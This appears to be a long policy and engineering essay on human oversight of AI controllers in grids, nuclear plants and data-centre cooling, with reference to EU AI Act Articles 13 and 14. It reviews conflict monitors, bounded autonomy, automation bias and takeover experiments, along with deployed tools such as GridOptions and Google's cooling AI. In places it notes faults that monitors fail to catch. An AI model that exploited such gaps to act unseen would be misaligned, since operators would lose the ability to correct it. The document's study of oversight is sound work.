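The monitor compares the lamps with a fixed list of forbidden combinations, so it works equally well whether the controller is a simple timer or a neural network. The resulting state is reasonably safe because drivers can still follow road signs and priority rules, but queues grow and busy junctions become riskier, especially if many of them fail together.

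The monitor also does not detect problems that aren't on its list. An AI controller that gave a hospital's access road five seconds of green every four minutes would never trigger it. Operators would have to spot the queue on their cameras, and would normally have several minutes to do it. It is sensible to have a simple device prevent collisions and a person deal with bad timing.

A grid can use the same idea for individual devices, as overvoltage relays do. The network as a whole has no equivalent of the flashing junction, because shutting it down would cause the blackout that everyone is trying to prevent.

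### Bounded autonomy

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose varying the form of oversight with the task. They argue that AI handles variation like that in its training data but struggles with cascading failures and crises that nobody modelled. In those conditions it may fail to act, act wrongly or repeat earlier responses, much as the Grid Mind program did in simulation. People are not reliable in a crisis either, because stress and too much information degrade their judgement. Their proposal, "bounded autonomy", therefore lets AI act freely only within set limits and keeps people in control of the most consequential decisions.

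Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes of oversight. The last column applies them to the calculations above.

| Mode | People's role | Suggested use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | No routine part, but the system has predefined limits and fallbacks | Split-second balancing, stopping cascading failures | Falling frequency |
| Human on the loop | Supervise, override or take back control | Steady operation, predictive maintenance | Line overload with 15 minutes to respond |
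| Human in the loop | Approve high-impact actions before they happen | Restoring or reconfiguring a service | Changing the pumping schedule while the tank drains |
| Human in command | Set goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation | Crises and large-scale failures | Deciding which districts lose power first |

A company may use several modes at once or switch between them. During a storm, for example, relays could disconnect customers automatically while operators approve each step of restoring supply.

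Sharma and Pursiainen also draw on two technical documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers non-AI safety functions placed around equipment that uses AI, which is roughly the role of a conflict monitor. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers whether people can observe an AI system, take control from it and verify that they can do so.

The framework is useful for sorting tasks but leaves the hardest boundaries undefined. Response time is one of its criteria, but it doesn't specify how many seconds or minutes separate one mode from the next. Its detailed examples are mostly robots that inspect pipes, cables and power lines, and it reports no tests with operators. It allows greater autonomy only where people can monitor and interrupt the system, yet it assigns full automation to tasks for which people are "physically too slow". These requirements are compatible only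 if "interrupt" includes switching the system off between emergencies.

### Automatic protection and limits set beforehand

Some protection must be automatic. A rule that required an operator's approval before relays disconnected customers at 49 Hz would cause blackouts. The need for speed doesn't justify using AI, though, because a simple relay is already fast. Engineers can also test a single-threshold relay at every relevant frequency, but they can't test a learned controller on every combination of a hundred inputs. A company that wants to use AI in this role should have to show what the AI does better than the relay.

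Article 14 may still require human oversight when AI takes on such a task. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the article requires effective oversight, which does not depend on a person taking part in every decision. A person can provide it by supervising from outside the decision chain, but not by merely rubber-stamping each output.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to limits that people set before a system acts. Its example is an AI agent that handles a researcher's correspondence and makes dozens of decisions an hour. The researcher specifies rules, values and conditions under which the agent must ask for help, later inspects what it did, and revises the instructions. The paper matches this arrangement to the abilities in Article 14(4). For example, inspecting the record helps people understand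 and monitor the system, and automatic tripwires that hand control to a person help them override and stop it.

Electricity grids have long worked in a similar way. The EU's emergency code sets how much demand relays disconnect at each frequency, so people have made the main decision years before the emergency. Baum and colleagues build on research into industrial supervision, which divides a supervisor's work into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. The faster the machine, the more of the supervisor's useful work consists of planning and learning from the results.

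*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, suggests using reversibility to decide which actions to allow a machine in advance. Its "action envelope" contains steps that the machine may take at speed because the organisation can reverse them soon enough. Other actions must wait for approval, and the machine may not take them if they cannot wait.

A tap step fits this envelope well because an operator can undo it in about a minute. Disconnecting customers does not fit, because restoring power, though easy, does not undo the harm to someone whose medical equipment stopped. Applied strictly, the test would keep AI out of emergency disconnection, even though speed matters most there. *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly argues that reviewing actions afterwards is not enough if irreversible results would leave an unacceptable risk. An AI system that disconnected customers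 would need narrow limits from the start, such as a fixed list of districts and a maximum share of demand per step.

Limits can also give operators more time. If a separate device blocks the voltage controller after two tap steps that produce no measured change, the true voltage in the stuck-sensor case stops at 1.025, well inside its limit, and the operator can investigate without a two-minute deadline. However, the device may sometimes block a correct action, for example when the voltage is falling so fast that two correct steps only hold it level.

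This only works for faults that somebody foresaw. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written limits and regular inspections can also create an illusion of control while changing nothing. Their analysis of responsibility covers only one person supervising AI agents, and they say it needs further work before it covers institutions or several interacting agents. A network company is an institution, and the two controllers that keep correcting each other across a border are interacting systems. However, a voltage limit is much easier to state and enforce than an instruction to handle a colleague's email tactfully.

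Who should set the limits is partly unsettled. Baum and colleagues treat this mainly as the deployer's task under Article 26, with the provider responsible for building a system that can accept and enforce the limits. They leave open whether a deployer's own limits could count as a substantial modification of the system, which would make the deployer its provider. That uncertainty could perversely discourage a network company from tightening a vendor's settings. A provider could reduce the risk by including an adjustable range in its original conformity assessment.

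There is a persuasive case for counting such limits as oversight, but they cannot be all of it, because Article 14 applies while a system is in use and Baum and colleagues present advance limits as a complement to intervention. Even for protection that acts in milliseconds, operators should therefore be able to see whether it is armed, what its present limits are and whether its fallback is ready. They also need the authority to change its mode before a disturbance occurs. If a storm is due in three hours and the AI system has never handled the loss of two lines, the operator has enough time to switch to the simple relays.

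## Experiments with people who supervise automation

The time condition assumes that an operator notices a fault, understands it and acts without losing minutes. Researchers have studied for decades how well people do this when a machine normally does the work. Most of their experiments used conventional automation or a simulated decision aid, and few used learned controllers like the one in the voltage example, so the results are better evidence about human supervisors than about AI.

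### What automation leaves to people

Much of this research tests an argument from the psychologist Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest. The remaining tasks are often the hard ones, such as taking over when something has gone wrong, and the automation has removed the routine work that would have kept operators in practice.

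Operators lose manual control skills they don't use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting the target. Someone who has only watched an automated plant for years may control it like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether an oscillation comes from the fault or from their own clumsy control. In the voltage example, an operator who has not moved a tap by hand since the controller was installed might move one too far, see the voltage swing and suspect a second broken sensor.

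Operators also need to know what the process is doing now and what to expect next. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the plant. When a power line is overloaded, operators typically have 15 minutes in total to respond. Bainbridge's figure describes shift changes rather than emergencies, and operators can act with less preparation, but they then decide with very little information about the state of the network.

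Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Alarms therefore have to do the basic monitoring for rare faults, but someone then has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The hourly comparison of readings from neighbouring substations, suggested earlier for the network company, could fail in the same way.

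Bainbridge also argued, as Green does, that people cannot properly check a machine that does the job better than they do. They can only judge whether its results look acceptable, and Bainbridge called even that "an impossible task" when a company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

Automatic control can also hide a developing failure by compensating for it until it no longer can, as when the voltage controller runs out of taps. Bainbridge recommends that the automation monitor for unusual movements as well as values outside their limits, and that it fail obviously.

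How much this matters depends on whether the process can be stopped. Where a shutdown is simple and inexpensive, Bainbridge recommends an automatic one. For a process that has to keep running, such as a grid, the right approach depends on how quickly failures develop. If engineers can't provide a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they can carry them out without thinking.

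Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, far more often than in the monthly fallback-control exercise described earlier. Where that is impractical, operators need simulator training in general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

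*Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier studies and experience in industry, and doesn't measure how large these effects are. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded from case studies in three technology-dependent fields that the problems had persisted even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. Estimating the size of the effects requires experiments in which the automation fails.

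### Taking over after a failure

In an early experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and had to continue when it failed. They then made decisions more slowly, and the slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness, knowing what is happening in a system and what is likely to happen next. The loss of awareness depended on how much control participants had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought its most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving an answer.

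If they are right, an accurate screen is not enough to prepare an operator to take over. An operator who had chosen the last ten tap steps would be better prepared to continue alone than one who had watched the controller choose them, even if both were looking at the same voltages.

Individual experiments on this question gave mixed results, and most were small. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They expected more automation to improve performance and reduce workload while it worked, but to make people perform worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

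To compare very different tasks, the meta-analysis ranked the versions of each system by "degree of automation". The stages of the work are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree rises when a machine does more within one stage or takes over a later one. In the voltage example, a program that predicts low voltage has a lower degree than one that recommends a tap step, and the controller that moves the tap has the highest.

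For each experiment, the researchers then calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. The correlation ranges from +1, where every increase in automation came with a better or higher result, to −1, where every increase came with a worse or lower one. They averaged the correlations across experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
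|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation was the clearest result. Performance after a breakdown declined in five of the nine experiments that measured it. The averages show the direction and consistency of the effects but not their size, because a half-second delay counts as much as a complete failure to take over if both are statistically significant.

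The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared help with analysis against help with choosing an action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but it is not decisive because only two of the six experiments measured this. It is still plausible that people who choose the action themselves have to keep thinking about the state of the system, which would explain the correlation and agrees with Endsley and Kiris.

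A tool that recommends a tap change already makes the choice for the operator, so it belongs in the same category as the controller in the meta-analysis. But the Commission's draft guidelines often treat the operator's final decision as a reason to leave an advisory tool outside the Act's high-risk class, even though an operator who has accepted recommendations for two years may be nearly as unprepared as one who has watched a controller.

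Participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. They had usually learned the task shortly beforehand, and none had received training in which the automation failed. Licensed operators with years of experience and regular emergency drills might cope much better.

### Nuclear crews that did not show the trade-off

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among licensed crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear power plant. The crews used a computerised procedure system to carry out realistic procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of automated support. In some scenarios, a valve failed to close.

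Situation awareness increased with automation, contrary to the prediction. Automation did not have the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex workplaces.

Their earlier slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), describe three other experiments and what appears to be the same one, run in 2002 at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. In one of the other three, at a simulator of the French electricity company EDF, automated procedures made normal work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or performance after failures. One slide describes the participants as mostly engineers working alone, but a summary table lists them as licensed operators.

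In a 2009 study at Halden, the automation took the plant from a cold start to half power while operators, who had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, handled system failures. The researchers searched the recordings for moments when operators had lost track of events. They flagged 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which operators were following events. After plant specialists had examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

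Wickens and colleagues replied that the procedure experiment was not a proper test. Their most important objection was that the valve failed but the procedure system never did, and a working support tool may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. A test of the trade-off would have required the tool to become unavailable or recommend a wrong step.

The stuck sensor falls between these cases. Like the procedure system, the voltage controller works as designed, but a fault in the surrounding equipment makes its actions wrong. The grid operator would therefore have a misleading assistant, unlike the nuclear crews, whose assistant was reliable when their valve failed.

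Wickens and colleagues also dispute the measure of awareness. The experiment asked operators which plant parameters were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. In the slides, Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure by saying that it had picked up differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment. Those results show that it measures something, but not that it captures what an operator needs in the first minute of a failure.

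The sample was also small, with eight crews in each condition. By a rough calculation, a simple comparison of eight crews under two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is slightly larger than the normal spread between crews. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline. It also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance when something goes wrong.

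The operators' own ratings did fit the predicted pattern. With more automation, they reported more difficulty staying involved and cooperating with the system. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because measured performance had not declined. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserved more, and I expect a network company would agree if its own shift staff reported the same difficulties.

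In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so nobody can deduce performance in a power plant from performance in a laboratory task. This view has some merit, because professional crews divide the work, know the plant and expect trouble in a simulator. But by the same reasoning, nobody can apply the reassuring nuclear result to a grid, where a single operator may be on shift at night.

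The laboratory and nuclear experiments contradict each other less than the debate suggests. The laboratory experiments show that people often perform worse when the automation they depend on breaks down, but not how much worse professionals would perform. The nuclear experiments show that trained crews can use automation without losing track of the plant, at least while the automation works. A network company that installs an AI controller should therefore assume that its operators will find it harder to take over, unless simulator tests with those operators show otherwise.

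### Showing operators what the automation is doing

The obvious remedy is better information, which Article 13 relies on. Researchers call this transparency, meaning that the screen shows what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed nuclear crews in a full plant simulator. In two, the automation consisted of local devices such as controllers, protections and automatic programs. In the third, it carried out procedures and took control of plant operations. Transparency helped with the local devices but not with the automation that ran the plant.

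van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, give more detail in a review of 17 transparency experiments. For the local devices, the displays showed automatic activity right beside the component concerned, with extra screens for detailed monitoring and spoken messages in some cases. Crews reacted faster to disturbances, detected more deviations and completed more of their goals, and they found the work less complex.

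Operators reported better situation awareness when a message told them which equipment had failed and why, but not when it told them only which equipment had failed.

The researchers added separate screens for the automation that ran a plant start-up, showing the current step, alerts, past actions and upcoming actions. Workload, awareness and goal achievement stayed the same, but crews with these screens detected fewer process deviations and checked system information less often. This may be because they watched the screens about the automation instead of the plant. The experiments don't show whether this is right, because the third one changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared.

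The voltage controller has one narrow job, like the local devices, but it coordinates equipment at ten sites, like the plant-wide automation. The safer design would show each tap step next to its transformer on the ordinary grid diagram, beside the measured voltage, rather than on a separate AI screen. The message should also include a diagnosis where possible, such as "Three steps without effect, suspect the sensor", which is the kind of reason that helped the nuclear crews.

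### When transparency helped elsewhere

Across all 17 experiments, van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency tended to help people who had to judge a system's proposals or supervise it and step in. It helped less when people only watched. Workload rose in only two experiments, one in which participants looked at the displays for longer and one in which they had more text to read.

Most of the experiments involved work very different from that of a control room. Just over half concerned military tasks, often with unmanned vehicles, and only one paper concerned nuclear power. Twelve of the 17 used students or other non-experts. The number of participants ranged from 10 to 176.

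In a typical task, participants received plans for sending unmanned vehicles to defend a base or search an area, and had to choose the best plan or reject a faulty one. In several experiments, participants accepted more correct plans and rejected more faulty ones when the screen showed more of the system's reasoning. The task resembles an operator deciding whether to approve a tap step. But the system's errors in these experiments usually come from something it has not taken into account, such as a change in the mission or the weather, which participants can see for themselves, whereas a stuck sensor gives the operator wrong information too.

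An explanation can also repeat what is already obvious. In one experiment, participants supervised a robot that reported an obstacle and the turn it was making. Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision did not improve their awareness. Telling a grid operator that the controller raised a tap to raise the voltage would probably not help either.

Even the common theory of what to display has uneven support. Eight of the 17 experiments used a model that sorts information into three levels: the system's goals and actions, its reasoning, and its predictions with their uncertainty. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) found that research teams had assigned the same information to different levels, and that performance improved as predicted in only some tests. They thought it was too early to accept the model as validated. A provider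 that displays all three levels may therefore still have little evidence that its operators would understand more.

In a more recent experiment, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Transparency improved the navigators' awareness, but they needed longer to understand the situation when the display included the system's reasoning. This matters for the time condition because an extra half-minute of reading is harmless while a water tank drains over seven hours, but it uses up a quarter of the two minutes an operator has left to stop a rising voltage.

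Showing operators how confident a system is may help less than the practice's popularity suggests. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that novices managing unmanned vehicles made better decisions when they saw the system's reasoning, while information about its confidence made no difference. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much of the reasoning to see, but participants' decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed setting. A provider therefore can't assume that operators will call up the right details from a menu when they need them.

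The experiment closest to Article 13's instructions for use involved a simplified ship-navigation task. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) told participants beforehand which features of the situation an imperfect decision aid took into account. The participants then followed the aid's advice more often and performed better. Information read before starting work can therefore change how people use a system. However, performance improved because participants complied more, whereas an operator facing a failing controller needs to know when to stop complying.

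### Relying on the system too much

People often rely more on automation when it is more transparent. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed and made people depend more on the automation. That dependence is welcome when the system is usually right. But *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that in some research, more transparency led people to use the automation less accurately because they became more inclined to agree with it.

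Article 14 expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Bauer cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

The percentage is a share of errors, not of all decisions. If the clinicians had made 22 errors in 200 readings, for example, ten would have come from following the AI, or 5 per cent of the readings. Clinicians read one scan at a time with the image in front of them, whereas a grid operator may have more instruments to compare and less time.

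None of the experiments described here tests whether warning people about automation bias reduces it. This is a serious gap, because a provider can address Article 14(4)(b) most cheaply with a warning in the manual, and a network company with a slide in a training course.

Practice with failures seems more likely to help. People often miss the first failure of an automated system but detect later ones better, which supports exercises in AESIA's "forced error" mode. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. AESIA avoids most of this problem by confining the mode to test environments, where operators know that the errors are deliberate. However, knowing this also makes the test easier than a real night shift.

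Another approach is to change the form of the advice. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) favour tools that give evidence for and against several options over tools that make one recommendation for the operator to accept or reject. If voltage is low, the screen might compare changing a transformer tap, switching out a reactor and doing nothing, with the likely result and remaining reserve for each. The operator would still have to choose, as the takeover research suggests people should.

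The framework, which covers electricity, rail and air traffic, also includes "mirroring", in which an AI system shows operators patterns in their own decisions. For example, it could show an operator that they had accepted the last 60 recommendations without opening the supporting data. Such feedback comes closer to making people aware of automation bias than a general warning does. But mirroring would also record operators' work in detail, and they might reasonably object if managers could see the results. The framework from Leyli-abadi and colleagues is conceptual, so both ideas still need trials with operators.

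Bainbridge describes an experiment by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer aid than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. A company that responds to automation bias by requiring staff to check every recommendation in full may exhaust them and lose the benefit of the tool.

### How far the experiments cover Article 14

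Of the five abilities in Article 14(4), understanding and monitoring a system (item a) has the most evidence, including some from licensed crews. But participants in a simulator know that something will probably go wrong during the session. An experiment lasting an afternoon cannot reproduce the eight months an operator may spend supervising a controller before its first serious fault.

Researchers have measured automation bias (item b) much more than the value of being aware of it. The experiments on interpreting output (item c) with ship navigators and unmanned vehicles are encouraging, but the researchers mostly assumed that the displayed data were correct. The results therefore provide little evidence about how operators perform when their screen and controller share a faulty sensor.

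Disregarding a recommendation (part of item d) is easy to test, and many of the transparency experiments tested it. Reversing an automated controller's action is a different task, especially if the controller repeats the action a minute later. In five of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review, participants supervised a system and could intervene, for example by steering a robot back onto its track. A robot off its track is much easier to recognise than a controller that is slowly using up its reserves.

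Stopping the system (item e) has the weakest support. In the takeover experiments, the automation breaks down and participants have to continue without it, so they never have to decide whether to switch off something that still appears to work. The experiments also don't test whether the process reaches a safe state. A grid operator would have to make that decision on incomplete evidence, knowing that an unnecessary stop could also cause problems, and then check that the fallback regulators were not following the same broken sensor.

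## AI tools already used in infrastructure

Data from control rooms that already use AI could show things that short experiments can't, such as how often operators overrule a tool once they are used to it. Very little of this data is public. Most published accounts come from the companies that built or bought the systems, and they give much more detail on savings than on overrides and failures.

Two systems are fairly well documented. The Dutch grid company TenneT has an advisory tool, GridOptions, that leaves every action to the operator. Google's data centre operators found it too much work to carry out an AI's cooling advice by hand, so the company let an AI controller run the cooling in several of its data centres.

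### How GridOptions produces its plans

GridOptions deals with congestion, which occurs when more power would flow through a line than it can carry. In the part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where TenneT first used the tool, new solar parks have changed the direction and size of the flows. Operators can pay producers to change their output (redispatch). They can also reroute power at almost no cost by changing the connections inside a substation. The lines there meet at heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two, and the power takes different paths through the surrounding lines.

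The problem is difficult because there are so many combinations. If each of the area's nine controllable substations had one coupler, and at most three could be open at a time, there would be 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130 possible layouts and more than 10⁵⁰ ways to choose a layout for each hour of the day. The real number is higher because a substation can have several configurations.

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how the first version narrows this down:

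1. It calculates the flow on every line for each permitted layout and each hour. It does this for the complete grid and for the loss of any single element, the "N-1" test that grid companies use as a standard of security. To save time, it uses an approximation that leaves out voltage.
2. It selects layouts that stay within the limits for many hours in a row.
3. It treats the day as a route through these layouts. Line loading, switching actions and open couplers all add to the cost of a route, and a shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest one. The tool repeats this with many random weightings, so one plan may keep line loading low while another needs very little switching.
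4. It groups similar plans and picks the best few from each group, which usually leaves 20 to 30.
5. It checks these with the full simulator that TenneT uses in daily operations.

None of these steps uses a trained model, and the developers of GridOptions mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up. Leyli-abadi and colleagues nevertheless call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission company. Researchers can learn from its use how operators handle computer-generated plans, but not how they handle the more unusual faults of a learned controller.

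### What TenneT's operators see and decide

Operators use GridOptions in the evening, when TenneT checks whether the grid will be secure the next day. A table compares the plans hour by hour, showing the highest line loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. It turns yellow or red when the loading passes a warning threshold. The first plan keeps all couplers closed, which operators prefer if the grid allows it. For any other plan, they can open the results for each possible outage and see the new switch positions, drawn in the same style as in their control system.

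The operator then chooses a plan, changes one or ignores them all. GridOptions has no access to the switches, so it needs no stop button. But if an operator abandons a plan halfway, the opened couplers stay open until somebody closes them, and closing them may bring the overload back.

TenneT's first deployment of the tool offered operators the same short list of plans every day, with fresh calculations of how each plan would perform. Calculating new plans daily took too long, and Viebahn and colleagues feared that unfamiliar plans would overload operators, who have to understand a plan thoroughly before they can use it. The developers used past data to work out new candidates separately, and discussed them with operators before updating the list, perhaps once a month.

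A list of plans based on past days is a sensible way to keep operators familiar with what they are approving, but it is least likely to contain the right plan for a very unusual day.

According to the makers, simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. That would bring a line expected to reach 110 per cent of its limit down to roughly 90 to 100 per cent. In one example, switching two substations in the morning removed several hours of congestion. The makers also say the plans are significantly better than those operators usually consider, but they do not show the data for this comparison. They also do not report how often operators followed a plan or correctly rejected one.

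The best indication of what operators would reject comes from a study by the grid companies Elia Group and TenneT. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed grid layouts to operators and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. They then turned the objections into rules for the software. This kind of oversight is useful because one operator's objection can improve every later plan. But the operators judged the proposals on a screen, without having to deal with an overloaded line at the time.

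Newer research at TenneT suggests that the search for plans can also miss good ones, so operators never see them. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds every best trade-off within set limits on switching. For one heavily congested day, the method took less than three minutes once the line flows were known. It found plans with little switching and no calculated overloads that a common type of approximate search had missed. The paper does not compare the method with GridOptions, which also uses approximate search.

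Groeneveld and colleagues warn that passing their simplified check does not prove that a layout is safe for voltage, stability or protection devices. GridOptions runs a fuller calculation on its final plans, but its makers still list voltage deviations and dynamic security among possible extensions. So an operator who sees a row with no red still has several things to check.

### An overload that nobody forecast

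*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) is a study of TenneT's control room by a design student at Delft University of Technology, who watched eight operators during the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, and spoke with four of them. The study is not independent, since TenneT hosted it and Viebahn, one of the makers of GridOptions, was the company mentor, but it is still fairly critical of the tools.

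GridOptions was at an early stage, and operators compared its suggestions with their own judgement. It was one of many systems, and each operator had six screens and a shared wall of displays. Under pressure, some looked only at the bar charts of line loading. The forecasts behind the plans were updated every one to three hours and did not explain why a problem would occur.

During the visit, the loading of one connection rose to 110 per cent, although the forecast showed no congestion there. The senior operator prepared a backup plan and waited. At 120 per cent, alarms confirmed that the overload was serious. The operator tested two ways to reroute the power in the control system's simulation, but neither was enough. Redispatch would have taken too long. The operator then isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but left that part of the network without its usual backup.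 As a lasting solution, the operator arranged redispatch with two producers.

Only afterwards did the operator find the cause. A producer that had announced an output of zero was generating 70 MW.

Koster's step-by-step account of the incident doesn't mention GridOptions. The tool would probably have helped little, because it relies on the same forecasts and would have planned as if a switched-off plant were running. As in the earlier example of the stuck sensor, the input data was wrong. The operator discovered the error by comparing separate systems.

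### One screen for the whole control room

Grid companies call their broader plan for AI in the control room Hypervision. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) argued that adding more alarms had worked reasonably well until then, but operators could no longer absorb all the information. It proposed an assistant built around the operator's tasks.

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) lists four aims for Hypervision. It should bring data and tools together in one environment, put information in context, recommend actions, and let the operator and the AI respond to each other. Current tools mainly lack the last of these. GridOptions sends information only from the computer to the operator.

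In the design that Koster and colleagues propose, if a line failed without warning, the operator would tell the AI to search only the affected region and answer within five minutes. For problems later in the day, the operator could fix the layout of one substation and ask the AI for the best choice at a second. For the next day, the operator could test whether a plan made for one weather forecast would also work under another.

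Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include TenneT staff, want operators to be able to enter their own plans in GridOptions and compare them with the tool's. They also suggest an alert when the tool recommends something operators have not seen before. They say GridOptions still needs measures of uncertainty and robustness, and that assessing its risks under the AI Act is a necessary first step. GridOptions may well fall outside the high-risk class because it is an advisory tool.

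These proposals would help with some of the problems that Koster observed, but a single screen could also hide conflicts between data sources. The operator found the undeclared 70 MW because the forecast and the live measurement came from different systems and disagreed. If Hypervision merged them into one estimate, the operator might not see such a disagreement. The design would have to show conflicting sources side by side, even if it simplified everything else.

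### Google's cooling controller

Google took the opposite course from TenneT. In 2016 it introduced an AI system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling, and operators checked and applied them. The operators learned from it, for example, that spreading the cooling load over more equipment saved energy. But Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators said following the advice took too much effort and asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work.

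By 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The AI chose the best combination that met its safety limits and sent it to the data centre, where the local control system checked it again before applying it.

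Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Several of them restrict what the AI can do in the first place:

- The AI discards actions if it is not confident enough about their effects.
- It checks each action against limits that the data centre's operators have set, and the local control system then applies its own limits.
- Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

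The other safeguards govern the return to ordinary control. The system constantly monitors the connection between the cloud and the site, and checks that the cooling stays within its limits. If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also exit AI control at any time, and their commands override the AI's. In either case the change is gradual, and conventional rules are available as a fallback.

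As described, this is close to the recommendations in the engineering analysis. The local check is especially valuable because it does not depend on the AI's judgement. But it might not catch a wrong sensor reading, because a setting can be within every limit and still be wrong for the real temperature. The published account doesn't describe what operators see on their screens, so it is unclear how they would recognise such a case.

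Google reported that cooling was 12 per cent more efficient at launch than before AI control, and about 30 per cent more efficient after nine months. It described the system as safe and dependable but did not say how many times the system handed over control automatically or operators exited AI control. The account comes entirely from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, and the one operator quoted praises the system.

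### What later publications add

In the most informative follow-up, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues adapted Google's method for a university campus and for a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. DeepMind, Google and the building-technology company Trane carried out the project jointly, so this evidence also comes from the makers, but they are much more open here about what went wrong.

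In each trial, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand, and excluded the first two hours after each switch. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the comparison was fairer than one against a neglected system.

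The AI could send settings at any time, but they took effect only after an operator turned a switch. Control returned automatically to the ordinary rules if the AI exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce a permitted action. DeepMind and Trane could also disable the AI if they were uncomfortable with what it was doing. After a manual stop, the AI could not resume until Trane turned the switch again, so it could not undo an operator's correction a minute later.

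Luo and colleagues report that such handovers happened, but they don't say how often. In some cases, the limits contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action. Missing data and sensors that were stuck or gave impossible readings also caused problems. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but the team noticed others only by watching the controller closely or after control had switched away from it. The team had engineers who knew the model and were looking for problems, and an operator on an ordinary night shift would not have that support.

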